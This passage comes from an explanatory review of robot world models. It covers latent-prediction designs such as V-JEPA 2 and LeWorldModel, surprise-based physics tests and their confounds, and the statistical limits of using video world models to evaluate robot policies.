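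Nano's eighth place is therefore reasonable evidence that it makes many visible errors in robot scenes at low resolution and over 16 seconds. It is only weak evidence that Wan or Hunyuan models contact better, and it tells us nothing about the post-trained Super version. A fairer comparison would include that version, use the same clip length and resolution for every model, prompt each model as its developer recommends, and have people rate the clips without knowing which model made them.

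## Testing models that predict in latent space

People cannot check a latent model's predictions by eye, which the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes as the drawback of the approach. Researchers instead test whether a robot can plan with the predictions, whether a policy trained inside the model works on a real robot, and whether the model's prediction error rises when it is shown an impossible event.

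### Why predict a representation

The main argument for latent prediction is that the model can ignore irrelevant detail. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) point out that some of this detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is also unpredictable. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the underlying idea as the hypothesis that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation than in the original images.

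The best-known design of this kind is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A small example, LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Training repeats four steps on recordings of images and actions.

1. An encoder turns the current image into a list of 192 numbers, z.
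2. A predictor takes z and the action, and outputs a guess at the next list, ẑ.
3. The encoder turns the real next image into its own list.
4. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the squared distance between the guess and the real list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\left\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\right\|^2,\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\text{pred}(z_t,a_t)$$

The encoder can bring the loss to zero by outputting the same 192 numbers for a full cup, a broken cup and an empty table. The predictions are then always correct, but the model is useless. This failure is called *collapse*, and because it can happen, a low training loss is no evidence that a JEPA has learned anything.

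Developers have several defences. DINO-WM, an earlier latent world model, uses an encoder that somebody else has already trained and keeps it fixed. V-JEPA 2 gets its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training cannot adjust directly. LeWorldModel adds a second term to the loss, called SIGReg, that penalises any set of representations whose spread does not look like a bell curve in every direction:

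$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}T\!\left(Zu^{(m)}\right)$$

Z holds the representations of a batch of images. The software picks M random directions u (1,024 by default) and projects Z onto each, giving one number per image. The statistic T measures how far those numbers are from a standard Gaussian, or bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, every image lands on the same point, and T is large enough to outweigh the reduction in prediction error. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies testing single directions, since a distribution that is Gaussian along every direction is Gaussian as a whole. The weight λ is the only setting that needs much tuning. PLDM, the earlier model most like LeWorldModel, has six such weights.

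Representations can be well spread out and still leave out something important. Maes and colleagues trained small networks, called *probes*, to read physical quantities from LeWorldModel's representation of a simulated arm and cube. The probes recovered the cube's position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999) but hardly recovered its rotation about the vertical axis (0.16), which a robot would need in order to find the handle of a cup. The correlation for the gripper's rotation was 0.21, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM.

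There is also some direct evidence for ignoring pixels. When Maes and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct the image, its success rate on a simulated pushing task fell from 96% to 86%. This result comes from one task, with three training runs of each version, so it supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it.

### Planning towards a photograph

V-JEPA 2 is a much larger JEPA from Meta. Its billion-parameter encoder was trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representation of hidden patches. Those videos contain no robot commands. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of recordings of a teleoperated Franka arm. The result is V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for action-conditioned.

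An operator gives this model a photograph of the finished task, and the planner looks for movements that lead there.

1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal photograph into representations.
2. The planner samples 800 candidate movements at random.
3. For each candidate, the predictor outputs the representation that should follow, and the planner measures its distance from the goal:

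$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T})=\left\|P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\right\|_1$$

4. The planner keeps the best candidates and samples new ones around them. It does this ten times.
5. The arm makes the first movement of the winning plan, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

Here $z_k$ is the current representation, $s_k$ the gripper's position and $z_g$ the goal. The search in steps 2 to 4, called the cross-entropy method, tolerates some error in the model. In one reaching test, the movement with the lowest predicted distance pointed the right way but was only about half as long as the correct one. That error matters little if the arm can plan another movement afterwards.

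A planner that always tries to make the scene look more like the goal photograph is also short-sighted. To put a cup on a saucer, the gripper first has to go to the cup, which may make the scene look less like the goal. For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues therefore did part of the planning themselves by supplying two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked towards the three photographs in a fixed order, for 4, 10 and 4 movements.

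### Three claims that can fail separately

Developers of latent models tend to make three claims together, and a model can satisfy one of them without the others.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning is cheaper | Run the same search with a model that predicts pixels, on the same hardware and tasks | The pixel model succeeds as often for the same computing time |
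| The robot needs less robot data | Train rival systems on the same, shrinking set of robot recordings and test them somewhere new | A system without latent pretraining does as well on as few hours |
| The model has learned physics | Compare prediction error on matched possible and impossible events | Error is no higher for the impossible events |

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it in both laboratories with Octo, a policy trained by behaviour cloning, and in one with a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model.

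| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, 20 trials | Octo, 20 trials | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab, 10 trials | Cosmos, second lab, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

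There were few trials, but some of the gaps between models are too large to be luck. For picking and placing a cup, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 58% to 92% for V-JEPA 2-AC and 5% to 36% for Octo. The two models performed similarly at carrying a box, and every model failed most of the time at grasping one.

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes on the same graphics processor. V-JEPA 2-AC also tried ten times as many candidates, so the gap per prediction was even larger, at about 2 milliseconds compared with 300 for Cosmos.

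This is strong evidence that planning was faster with this latent model than with that video model, but weaker evidence about latent prediction in general. Cosmos had 7 billion parameters and generated its predictions by diffusion, which is slow because it refines each prediction repeatedly, so a smaller or faster video model would have reduced the difference. Its lower success rate may also come partly from the smaller search, since the planner had only 80 candidates in each round. Even the latent model's planner needed nearly five minutes of computing per object, at 16 seconds for each of 18 movements, while the best policies in the PhAIL test averaged 77 seconds per item on a different set of objects.

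The evidence on robot data is more mixed. According to Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2*, the model needs neither extensive robot data nor demonstrations of the task. Its 62 hours of robot data is very little compared with the 23,500 hours of teleoperation used for GR00T 2. Octo had also learned from over a million robot trajectories before Meta fine-tuned it on the collection of Franka recordings that the 62 hours came from. But Octo dates from 2024 and is a weak baseline by current standards. V-JEPA 2 also differs from it in architecture, video pretraining and control method, so the comparison cannot show which of these reduced the need for robot data.

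*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) pretrained a predictor on robot videos and instructions without action labels, then trained it to control a robot. The pretraining improved control. On a simulated robustness test, a model trained from scratch did not catch up with longer training, within the budget tried. This is good evidence that video without action labels can replace some of the labeled robot data, but it doesn't show how many hours of that data are saved.

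The term "zero-shot" also needs a qualification, because although the laboratories and objects were new to V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked well. Camera position matters because the model has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image, often with the robot's base out of view. A stricter test would fix the camera before the first trial, or let the developer of each rival system choose a position too.

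### How much of LeWorldModel's speed comes from predicting in latent space

LeWorldModel finishes a plan in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It is faster because its representation is more compact, leaving the predictor about 200 times fewer units to process. Both models predict in latent space, so the speedup is not evidence that latent prediction takes less compute than pixel prediction.

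Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel only in simulation. On Push-T, where a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, they used 50 test trajectories and trained each model three times. LeWorldModel succeeded on 96% on average, DINO-WM on 92% and PLDM on 78%. The lead over DINO-WM is two trajectories out of 50. LeWorldModel did better than both on a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse than both at crossing between two rooms. Crossing between rooms is the simplest of the four tasks, and Maes and colleagues suspect that its world has too little variety to spread the model's representations over a 192-dimensional bell curve.

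The goals were also close to the start. Each was a state that the recorded trajectory reached 25 steps later, while whole Push-T recordings average 196 steps. The tests therefore show that the model can plan a short stretch of a task. Maes and colleagues list short horizons as a limitation.

A planning score depends on the search method as well as the model. LeWorldModel scored 96% with the cross-entropy method, but the same trained model scored 26% with plain gradient descent. With Adam, another common method, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM scored 80%, which nearly removes the gap between them. A claim that one world model beats another at planning is therefore worth checking with more than one search method.

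### Training a policy inside the model

Planning requires a new search at every movement. The alternative is to train a policy beforehand inside the learned model. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next representation, a measure of success scores the outcome, and training makes successful actions more probable. The trained policy can then run without the model.

Models that predict in latent space are difficult to combine with a VLA, because a VLA takes in images and these models do not produce any. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) gives this mismatch as a reason why most VLA training in world models still uses models that generate pixels.

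*Dream to Remember* (2026) is probably the year's clearest test on a real robot. The researchers recorded six hours of an operator playing with a Franka arm, a cabinet and a drawer, and trained a latent world model on the recordings. They also trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks, and one classifier per task to recognise success. They then froze the world model, policy and classifiers, and trained only an addition that steers the policy's actions. This training took place entirely inside the world model, and they used the real arm at this stage only for evaluation.

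The frozen policy succeeded in 50% to 55% of attempts. Steering raised this by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points on the three tasks the researchers adapted it to, with 20 attempts at each. The 20-point gain is four more successes and could be chance by itself, but an average gain of 30 points over 60 attempts is very unlikely to be chance. The gains also persisted when the researchers trained on the tasks one after another, because the method rehearses earlier tasks inside the model.

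The attempts began from fixed starting positions, and the world model had learned from the same arm and furniture, so the result does not show that the method works in a new kitchen. The result is also not evidence for JEPA in particular, because the world model was a recurrent state-space model, an older latent design that usually learns by reconstructing images.

Other results from practice inside a world model vary widely. *WoVR* (2026) tested an earlier method, WMPO, which uses a generative world model, on two real arms, with 30 trials of each of three tasks on each arm. WMPO raised the success rate by 13.4 points on a precise Franka arm but only 3.4 points, or about three attempts in 90, on a noisier AgileX Piper. The researchers blame errors in the world model. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a much larger gain from world-model feedback, from 43.4% to 75.1% across four real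 tasks, so the approach can work. In that comparison, a competing method, VLA-JEPA, did worse than the policy had done before any reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to credit the gain to latent prediction.

Choosing between planning and training a policy is partly a trade-off between speed and success. *DepState-JEPA* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC and four related latent models both ways, and planning scored higher than the learned policy with all five, even though the policies also had some practice outside the model.

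### Measuring surprise

The claim that a latent model has learned physics needs a different kind of test. Developmental psychologists study babies who cannot yet speak by showing them possible and impossible events and timing how long they look. A *violation-of-expectation test* does something similar with a model, with prediction error in place of looking time. The model receives the first part of a video and predicts the representation of the rest, and the tester measures how far the prediction is from the real continuation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a matched pair of videos as

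$$S_{\text{VOE}}=E_{\text{impossible}}-E_{\text{possible}}$$

where E is the average prediction error, which the field calls *surprise*. A positive score counts as correct. A model that responds at random gets half the pairs right, so chance is 50%.

The two videos in a matched pair differ only in the event. This matters because some videos are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to physics. A cup that vanishes against a plain wall may produce less error than an ordinary cup in front of a rustling tree.

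*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) goes further by grouping its videos in sets of four. In one set, two videos show a ball rolling down a path with a brick in the way. In the possible video, the ball hits the brick and changes direction, and in the impossible one it passes straight through. The other two videos have no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and a sudden change of direction is not. A model that simply has more error whenever a ball turns gets the second pair right and the first pair wrong, so it scores 50%.

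The benchmark has 1,416 computer-generated videos, which test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and appearance, move continuously, and not pass through each other. In every scene the object is out of view for a time, sometimes because the camera turns away. Bordes and colleagues keep the answers to 344 of the videos secret.

| System | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
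|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | – |
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |

(The two language models answered a written question about each video. The others were scored by prediction error.)

V-JEPA had nearly solved the original benchmark, which used plain scenes and hid objects for shorter periods, but it scored close to chance on the new one. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the greater demand on memory explains part of the drop. The gap between people and models is also wider than it looks. People judged each video alone, which is harder than picking the odd one out of a pair, as the models did. Most models also ran about a dozen times with different settings, and the main-set column shows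 only the best result for each. On the held-out set, which allowed one run, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%. If the score counts the 172 pairs, its 95% interval is roughly 49% to 64%, which includes chance.

These scores are from 2025 and include none of the models that lead the field in late 2026, so they are a baseline, not an estimate of what AI can do now. Meta's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning accepts new entries on the 344 held-out videos. Meta keeps the answers private, so submitting there is the only way to get a score, which makes the leaderboard a good source for settling a forecast. But entrants can produce their answers by any method, so a high rank would show that a system can tell possible events from impossible ones, but not that its prediction error measures physics.

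### When the error follows something else

Maes and colleagues tested whether the prediction error of their model, LeWorldModel, rises when an event violates physics. In some simulated episodes they made objects jump to a random place halfway through, and in others they made an object change colour. Error rose significantly after the jump in all three environments, but did not rise significantly after the colour change. However, a jump across the screen is a crude violation, and a model's error can rise after one even if the model has learned very little physics.

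*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) questioned the whole method of using latent prediction error to measure physical surprise. It reports results from probes, which are simple classifiers, on V-JEPA 2's representations of IntPhys 2 videos. The probes could tell possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, where chance is 50%, and could tell which of four colour and brightness treatments a video had received 97.7% of the time.

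These two scores do not show that V-JEPA 2's error tracks appearance. They aren't comparable, because chance is 50% for one task and 25% for the other, and recognising a colour filter is much easier than judging an event. A probe also measures what a representation contains, while the prediction error may depend on other things. If anything, 57.9% slightly favours V-JEPA 2, since the same probe got 49.2% on VideoMAE2, a model trained to reconstruct pixels. On the simpler original IntPhys, the probe in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reached 70.1%.

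The stronger evidence is an experiment on the error itself. Hristov and colleagues generated videos of a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half of them the ball stops at platform height, and in the other half it carries on down. Across 256 arrangements, V-JEPA 2's average error depended on the movement and not on whether the movement was possible:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
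|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

A model that predicts only that falling objects keep falling would produce the same pattern. A tester who used only gaps would conclude that V-JEPA 2 had learned that objects need support, and one who used only platforms would conclude that it had not.

Hristov and colleagues also set an error threshold on separate scenes and used it to flag impossible events. The threshold was right 80.7% of the time over gaps and 27.1% over platforms. Overall, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

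Other tests showed that error also responds to changes unrelated to physics. V-JEPA 2 usually had higher error on a clip of one repeated frame than on the real video, and it had lower error when the colours were shifted throughout a clip. In that test, the encoder had access to the frames to be predicted, so the result applies to that way of scoring. Colour changes raised LeWorldModel's error. This is consistent with Maes and colleagues, who found that the rise was too small to be significant in their test.

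This criticism mostly does not apply to the planning results. When Hristov and colleagues gave LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a third model the wrong action for the same outcome, all three had more error, and a planner needs this sensitivity to actions. A planner also compares candidate movements from a single image, so the colour of the cup is the same for all of them. Surprise tests often compare different scenes, where differences in colour and lighting can affect the comparison.

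The experiment was limited to one family of simulated scenes with a narrow range of cameras and lighting, and the shadows around a platform differ from those around a gap. It shows that V-JEPA 2's error is an unreliable measure of physical surprise, but not how often that measure fails in real footage.

### Measuring only where the violation is visible

The usual score averages error over the entire video, but an impossible event, such as a ball passing through a brick, may take up only a few frames and a small part of the picture. Xu and Cai propose measuring error only where and when the event occurs. They find the first frame in which the object looks different in the possible and impossible videos, mark the area where its outlines differ, and average the error over the patches that overlap that area.

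The study compared a local measure with a whole-video measure on 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts dataset, using a small V-JEPA model trained partly on video from babies' head cameras. Both measures were right on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. Only the local measure was right on 24, and only the whole-video measure on 19. The measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs, and neither beat chance overall.

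The local measure sometimes lowered the scores of larger or differently trained models. One model, trained on another collection of infant video, passed about 80% of the tests of continuous movement when scored on the whole video but only 54% when scored on the marked patches. Most of its apparent success must have come from parts of the picture where nothing impossible was happening. The score of a much larger V-JEPA was higher on the patches, at 73% compared with about 68% on the whole video.

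Local measurement can thus show when a model gets a correct score for the wrong reason. It would probably not improve V-JEPA 2's result in the platform-and-gap experiment, because a ball that stops and a ball that falls differ in exactly the patches the method selects. It also requires a matched pair with marked outlines, which a tester can make in a simulator but a working robot never has.

### What a sound surprise claim requires

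Hristov and colleagues list six checks. They call two of them decisive for anyone who wants to use prediction error as a measure of physical surprise: impossible events must have higher error than possible ones within each relevant condition, and a fixed threshold must keep working in new scenes. Together with the local measure, these checks give a workable standard for testing, for example, a laboratory's claim that its model has learned that a cup needs support.

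1. The test includes cups released above a table and cups released beyond its edge, with the same movements in both. The laboratory reports the two settings separately, since an average would hide opposite errors.
2. The result holds when the cup and the room are another colour for the whole video. The laboratory also reports the error on frozen frames.
3. The extra error appears around the cup, at the moment when it hovers or sinks into the table.
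4. There are enough pairs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, the laboratory needs about 190 independent pairs, slightly more than the held-out set of IntPhys 2 contains.
5. If the claim is that the model can detect impossible events, the laboratory sets the threshold on other scenes and reports both false alarms and missed violations.

The fifth condition is unnecessary for research that only compares paired videos, but essential if a robot will stop whenever its prediction error jumps. At the false-alarm rate Hristov and colleagues measured, that robot would stop most of the times it set a cup down correctly.

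## Using world models to evaluate robot policies

Real trials take up people's time as well as robots'. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 rollouts of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran 4,186 rollouts inside a video world model in about 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, with no manual resets. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) at the video company Runway suggested in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* that such simulation is becoming "a practical substitute for hardware evaluation".

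A world model can be used to evaluate a robot policy only if the policy's score inside the model matches its score on a robot. The models in this section generate video because most policies need images as input.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a policy puts the cup on the saucer.

1. Someone photographs the real table with the cup and saucer in place. This is the only real image the policy will see.
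2. The policy receives the image and the instruction, and outputs a chunk of actions.
3. The world model takes the image and the actions, and generates the next frames.
4. The policy receives the newest generated frame and outputs its next chunk. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a time limit.
5. A judge, usually a vision-language model, looks at the clip and decides whether the cup ended up on the saucer.
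6. The laboratory repeats this from many starting photographs to get a predicted success rate. To find out whether the prediction can be trusted, it does the same for several policies whose success rates on a real robot it already knows.

Some studies leave out step 4. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) took the recorded actions of six policies from the RoboArena leaderboard, with 90 real sessions for each, and used a world model to predict their outcomes. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. But the policies had chosen those actions in response to real images. If the cup slipped, the policy probably went back for it, and that movement gives the world model information about the slip. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can predict the outcomes of known actions, but weaker evidence that it can evaluate a policy that nobody has run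 on a robot yet.

### How errors build up over a rollout

In a closed loop, each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. If the model draws a cup a centimetre too far left, later frames continue from that position, and the policy reaches for the wrong place.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose each generated segment has a probability ε of ruining something essential, for example by making the cup vanish. The chance that a rollout of K segments stays intact is

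$$(1-\varepsilon)^K$$

If each segment has a 2% chance (ε) of an error that ruins the rollout, about 60% of 25-segment rollouts avoid such an error. If the judge counts every ruined rollout as a failure, a policy with a true success rate of 90% scores about 54%. Real errors are not independent, as this calculation assumes, but it shows why a world model that looks excellent over two seconds may still evaluate policies poorly over thirty.

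*dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift by giving world models a series of movements and then the same movements in reverse. A perfect model would return to its starting image. The table shows the perceptual difference between the first and last frames, so lower is better. WorldGym, Ctrl-World and the model from *WorldEval* (2025) are earlier evaluators.

| Model | 5 steps out and back | 20 steps out and back |
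|---|---|---|
| WorldEval | 0.216 | 0.531 |
| WorldGym | 0.191 | 0.482 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.149 | 0.370 |
| dWorldEval without memory | 0.177 | 0.411 |
| dWorldEval | 0.130 | 0.243 |

The memory is a handful of earlier frames that the model keeps for reference. In a simulated test with several camera views, removing it lowered the correlation with true success rates from 0.910 to 0.786. The round-trip test should be paired with another test, because a model that ignored every command and never moved anything would get a perfect score.

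Another remedy is to train the model on its own generated frames, so that its training includes its own mistakes. Jeon and colleagues found that this teaches the model to follow actions less closely, because the recorded actions may not match the generated frames. For example, the recorded action may close the gripper on a cup that is somewhere else in the generated frame. Their method, Step Forcing, takes the model only one small step into its own output and sometimes uses the real recording instead. Both parts help. On the wrist camera, removing the self-generated step raised a standard measure of video error from 231 to 259, and removing the real recordings raised it to 294.

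### Why failed grasps turn into successes

A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show a cup rising even when the gripper has missed it, because its training data contains few misses. When Li and colleagues gave several models the actions of a missed grasp, WorldGym generated a successful pickup and WorldEval generated objects that were not there.

Adding failures to the training data helps, but may not be enough. Li and colleagues trained all the models on the same data, including failed rollouts, then measured each model's error in predicting the changes between frames. WorldGym's error was 0.347 on successful attempts and 0.650 on failed ones, while dWorldEval's was 0.315 and 0.352. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how actions enter the network. Most video models receive actions as a side input, which patterns learned from ordinary video can override,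 but dWorldEval processes actions and images in one sequence.

Ma and colleagues found something similar with a single base model. Its trajectory accuracy was 0.158 without actions and only 0.162 when they fed in the actions through a side channel called cross-attention. Accuracy rose to 0.353 when they instead drew the commanded movement as a map aligned with the image.

False successes in a world model can ruin a comparison between policies. The clearest example comes from *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, in which Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested an early version of WorldGym against the LIBERO simulator. They ran OpenVLA normally, and then with random noise added to its actions.

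| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task sets | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With a lot of noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues concluded that the world model preserves rankings. It does among the three noisy policies, but not when the policy in the first row is included. The world model gave a policy that fails nine times in ten a higher score than one that succeeds two times in three. The eight-point difference is within the margin of error, so the fair conclusion is that the scores did not distinguish the two policies. The world model was trained on OpenVLA's normal rollouts, so the noisy actions were unlike its training data.

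Both kinds of error fit in one formula. Let s be the real success rate, m the share of real successes that look like failures, and f the share of real failures that look like successes. The predicted rate is

$$\hat S = s(1-m)+(1-s)f = f+s\,(1-f-m)$$

Drift mostly raises m, and invented successes raise f. If both are 0.3 for every policy, a policy with a real success rate of 90% scores 66% and one with a real rate of 10% scores 34%. Both predictions are off by 24 points, but they rank the policies correctly and their correlation with the real rates is 1. The ranking can be wrong when m or f differs between policies. For example, a policy that narrowly misses the cup may get more false successes than one that reaches for the teapot.

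### How closely predictions have matched real robots

Jeon and colleagues found the highest correlation in closed-loop tests, 0.989 between eight policies' average grades in a world model and their scores in RoboArena, where volunteers compare policies on real Franka arms. They trained the world model on DROID, a large collection of Franka arm recordings, and started it from photographs taken in RoboArena. Each policy acted for 30 simulated seconds per rollout, and GPT-4o graded the clips from 0 to 5.

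The same team also presented the pipeline in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, where they called it WorldArena and reported 4,188 rollouts. Both names refer to one study, so they count as one piece of evidence. Shang and colleagues released a separate benchmark, also called WorldArena, in February 2026. It compares world models on several uses, and *World Model for Robot Learning* notes that policy evaluation is one of them.

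The figure of 0.989 depends on the grading. The judge gives a 3 if the world model breaks down just as the robot touches the object, and a 4 if that happens later in the interaction, so a policy gets credit for what it did before the cup dissolved. The correlation is lower with other choices:

| Judge | Grades from 0 to 5 | Plain success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

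In about 100 rollouts that people also graded, GPT-4o's grades were about one point higher than people's on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Adding one point to every grade would not change the correlation, but it would bias an estimate of how often the robot succeeds. The study can't be used to estimate that anyway, because a RoboArena score is a relative rating.

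Li and colleagues directly compared success rates in their world model with those on a real two-armed AgileX robot, using five tasks such as placing a cup on a mat. The correlation was 0.918. Their model predicts a progress score along with each frame, so it needs no separate judge to decide whether an attempt succeeded. It had trained on 5,200 recordings of the same five tasks on the same robot, 1,000 of them failures, so the test did not cover unfamiliar tasks or robots.

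*PlayWorld* (2026) trains on a robot's own unsupervised play, which includes many slips and misses, rather than relying on demonstrations. The correlation between its simulated results and real ones was 0.877, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy. In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a high correlation with real success rates for the later version of WorldGym. PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, a third-party summary, gives that correlation as 0.78.

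These numbers can't be used to rank the evaluators, since each study chose its own policies, tasks and robots. Changing the settings of a single evaluator can also change how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on WorldGym's 17 real-robot tasks inside five world models. When the researchers cut generation to two refinement steps to speed it up, the older policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some of the models, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot.

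### What the 324,000 rollouts in WMBench are

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, looks much larger than any of these studies. The abstract reports over 324,000 simulated policy rollouts paired with real robot executions, but the method section describes these as rollout segments, taken from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. Each full episode contains about 20 to 30 segments, so there are roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

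The episodes are closed-loop runs, so they are more than replays of recorded actions. Three people graded each one against the matching real run:

- 3: right outcome, convincing video
- 2: right outcome, flawed video
- 1: wrong outcome, convincing video
- 0: wrong outcome, collapsed video

This grade mixes two things, so an average can hide which one a model is good at. A model that always gets a 2 predicts every outcome correctly, while a model that gets a 3 half the time and a 1 half the time has the same average but gets half the outcomes wrong. The share of episodes graded 2 or 3 would be a better measure of an evaluator.

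GigaWorld-1, the world model that came out of the study, is 14.9% better than Wan 2.2 on what the introduction calls the core evaluator-alignment metric. That metric averages six automatic measures, including image quality and how closely the arm follows its path, but doesn't include any policy's success rate. A closed-loop test on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes, provides more relevant evidence. GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of the competition entries used for comparison, which often predicted too many successes.

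### What a correlation of 0.989 proves

With only eight policies, chance could in principle explain a good deal. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r over n policies is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh} r\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For r = 0.989 and n = 8, the interval is about 0.94 to 0.998, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. For the plain success rates, with r = 0.901, the interval is much wider, from 0.54 to 0.98.

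The larger worry is the choice of policies. Correlation rewards an evaluator for separating the hopeless from the excellent, and a few very weak policies can make that easy. Take eight invented policies:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 18% |
| C | 30% | 33% |
| D | 45% | 44% |
| E | 60% | 62% |
| F | 80% | **82%** |
| G | 84% | 79% |
| H | **88%** | 75% |

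(Bold marks the best policy in each column.)

The correlation is 0.99, but the evaluator ranks the best three policies, F, G and H, in exactly the reverse order. A laboratory that trusted it would choose F and lose eight percentage points. Laboratories need an evaluator mainly to choose among these three, because they can usually tell without help that H is better than A.

A world model's predictions can correlate strongly with true success rates and still misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a fine-tuned Wan 2.2 model on eight versions of one policy, with 300 attempts each, and treated results from a simulator as the true success rates. The correlation between predicted and true rates was 0.91. The best three versions had true success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, but the model predicted about 67%, 69% and 67%, which put the best version last of the three by a fraction of a point.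 PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly.

A rank correlation, which uses only the policies' order, is a partial safeguard. It is 0.905 in the invented example and 0.970 for Jeon and colleagues, so their ranking can contain at most a minor reversal. But swapping only the best two of eight policies still leaves a rank correlation of 0.976. Many studies also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. This measure finds, for each policy, the largest real gap between it and any policy that the evaluator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps. In the example it is 2.5 percentage points, or 0.025. Li and colleagues report 0.013 for dWorldEval in simulation and up to 0.039 for its rivals.

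Comparing versions of one policy from different stages of training makes a high correlation even easier to achieve. *RoboScape* (2025) reports 0.953 for a simulated lifting task, using versions saved at regular intervals until training finished. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect, because an evaluator can score well by predicting lower success rates for stacking than for pushing. *Physical Canvas* (2026) avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for each of four real tasks. One of its world models averaged 0.602, and an improved version averaged 0.885.

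### When the success rate itself matters

A laboratory that wants to know whether its robot will pass the 90% mark in the household trial needs an estimate of the robot's success rate as well as its rank among other policies. In PrimeSim's test, the average error in predicted success rate was 2.8 percentage points for the new model and 8.3 for the fine-tuned Wan model. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points on simulated two-armed tasks, mainly by training the model not to complete failed grasps. A difference of seven points separates a robot that passes the trial comfortably from one that almost always fails it. Both studies measured error against results from a simulator, not from real robots.

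A world model's errors are harder to measure against real robots, because the real success rates are uncertain too. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of its models made tasks look easier than they were, but it had only five real attempts for each policy and task. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with any true success rate from about 23% to 88%.

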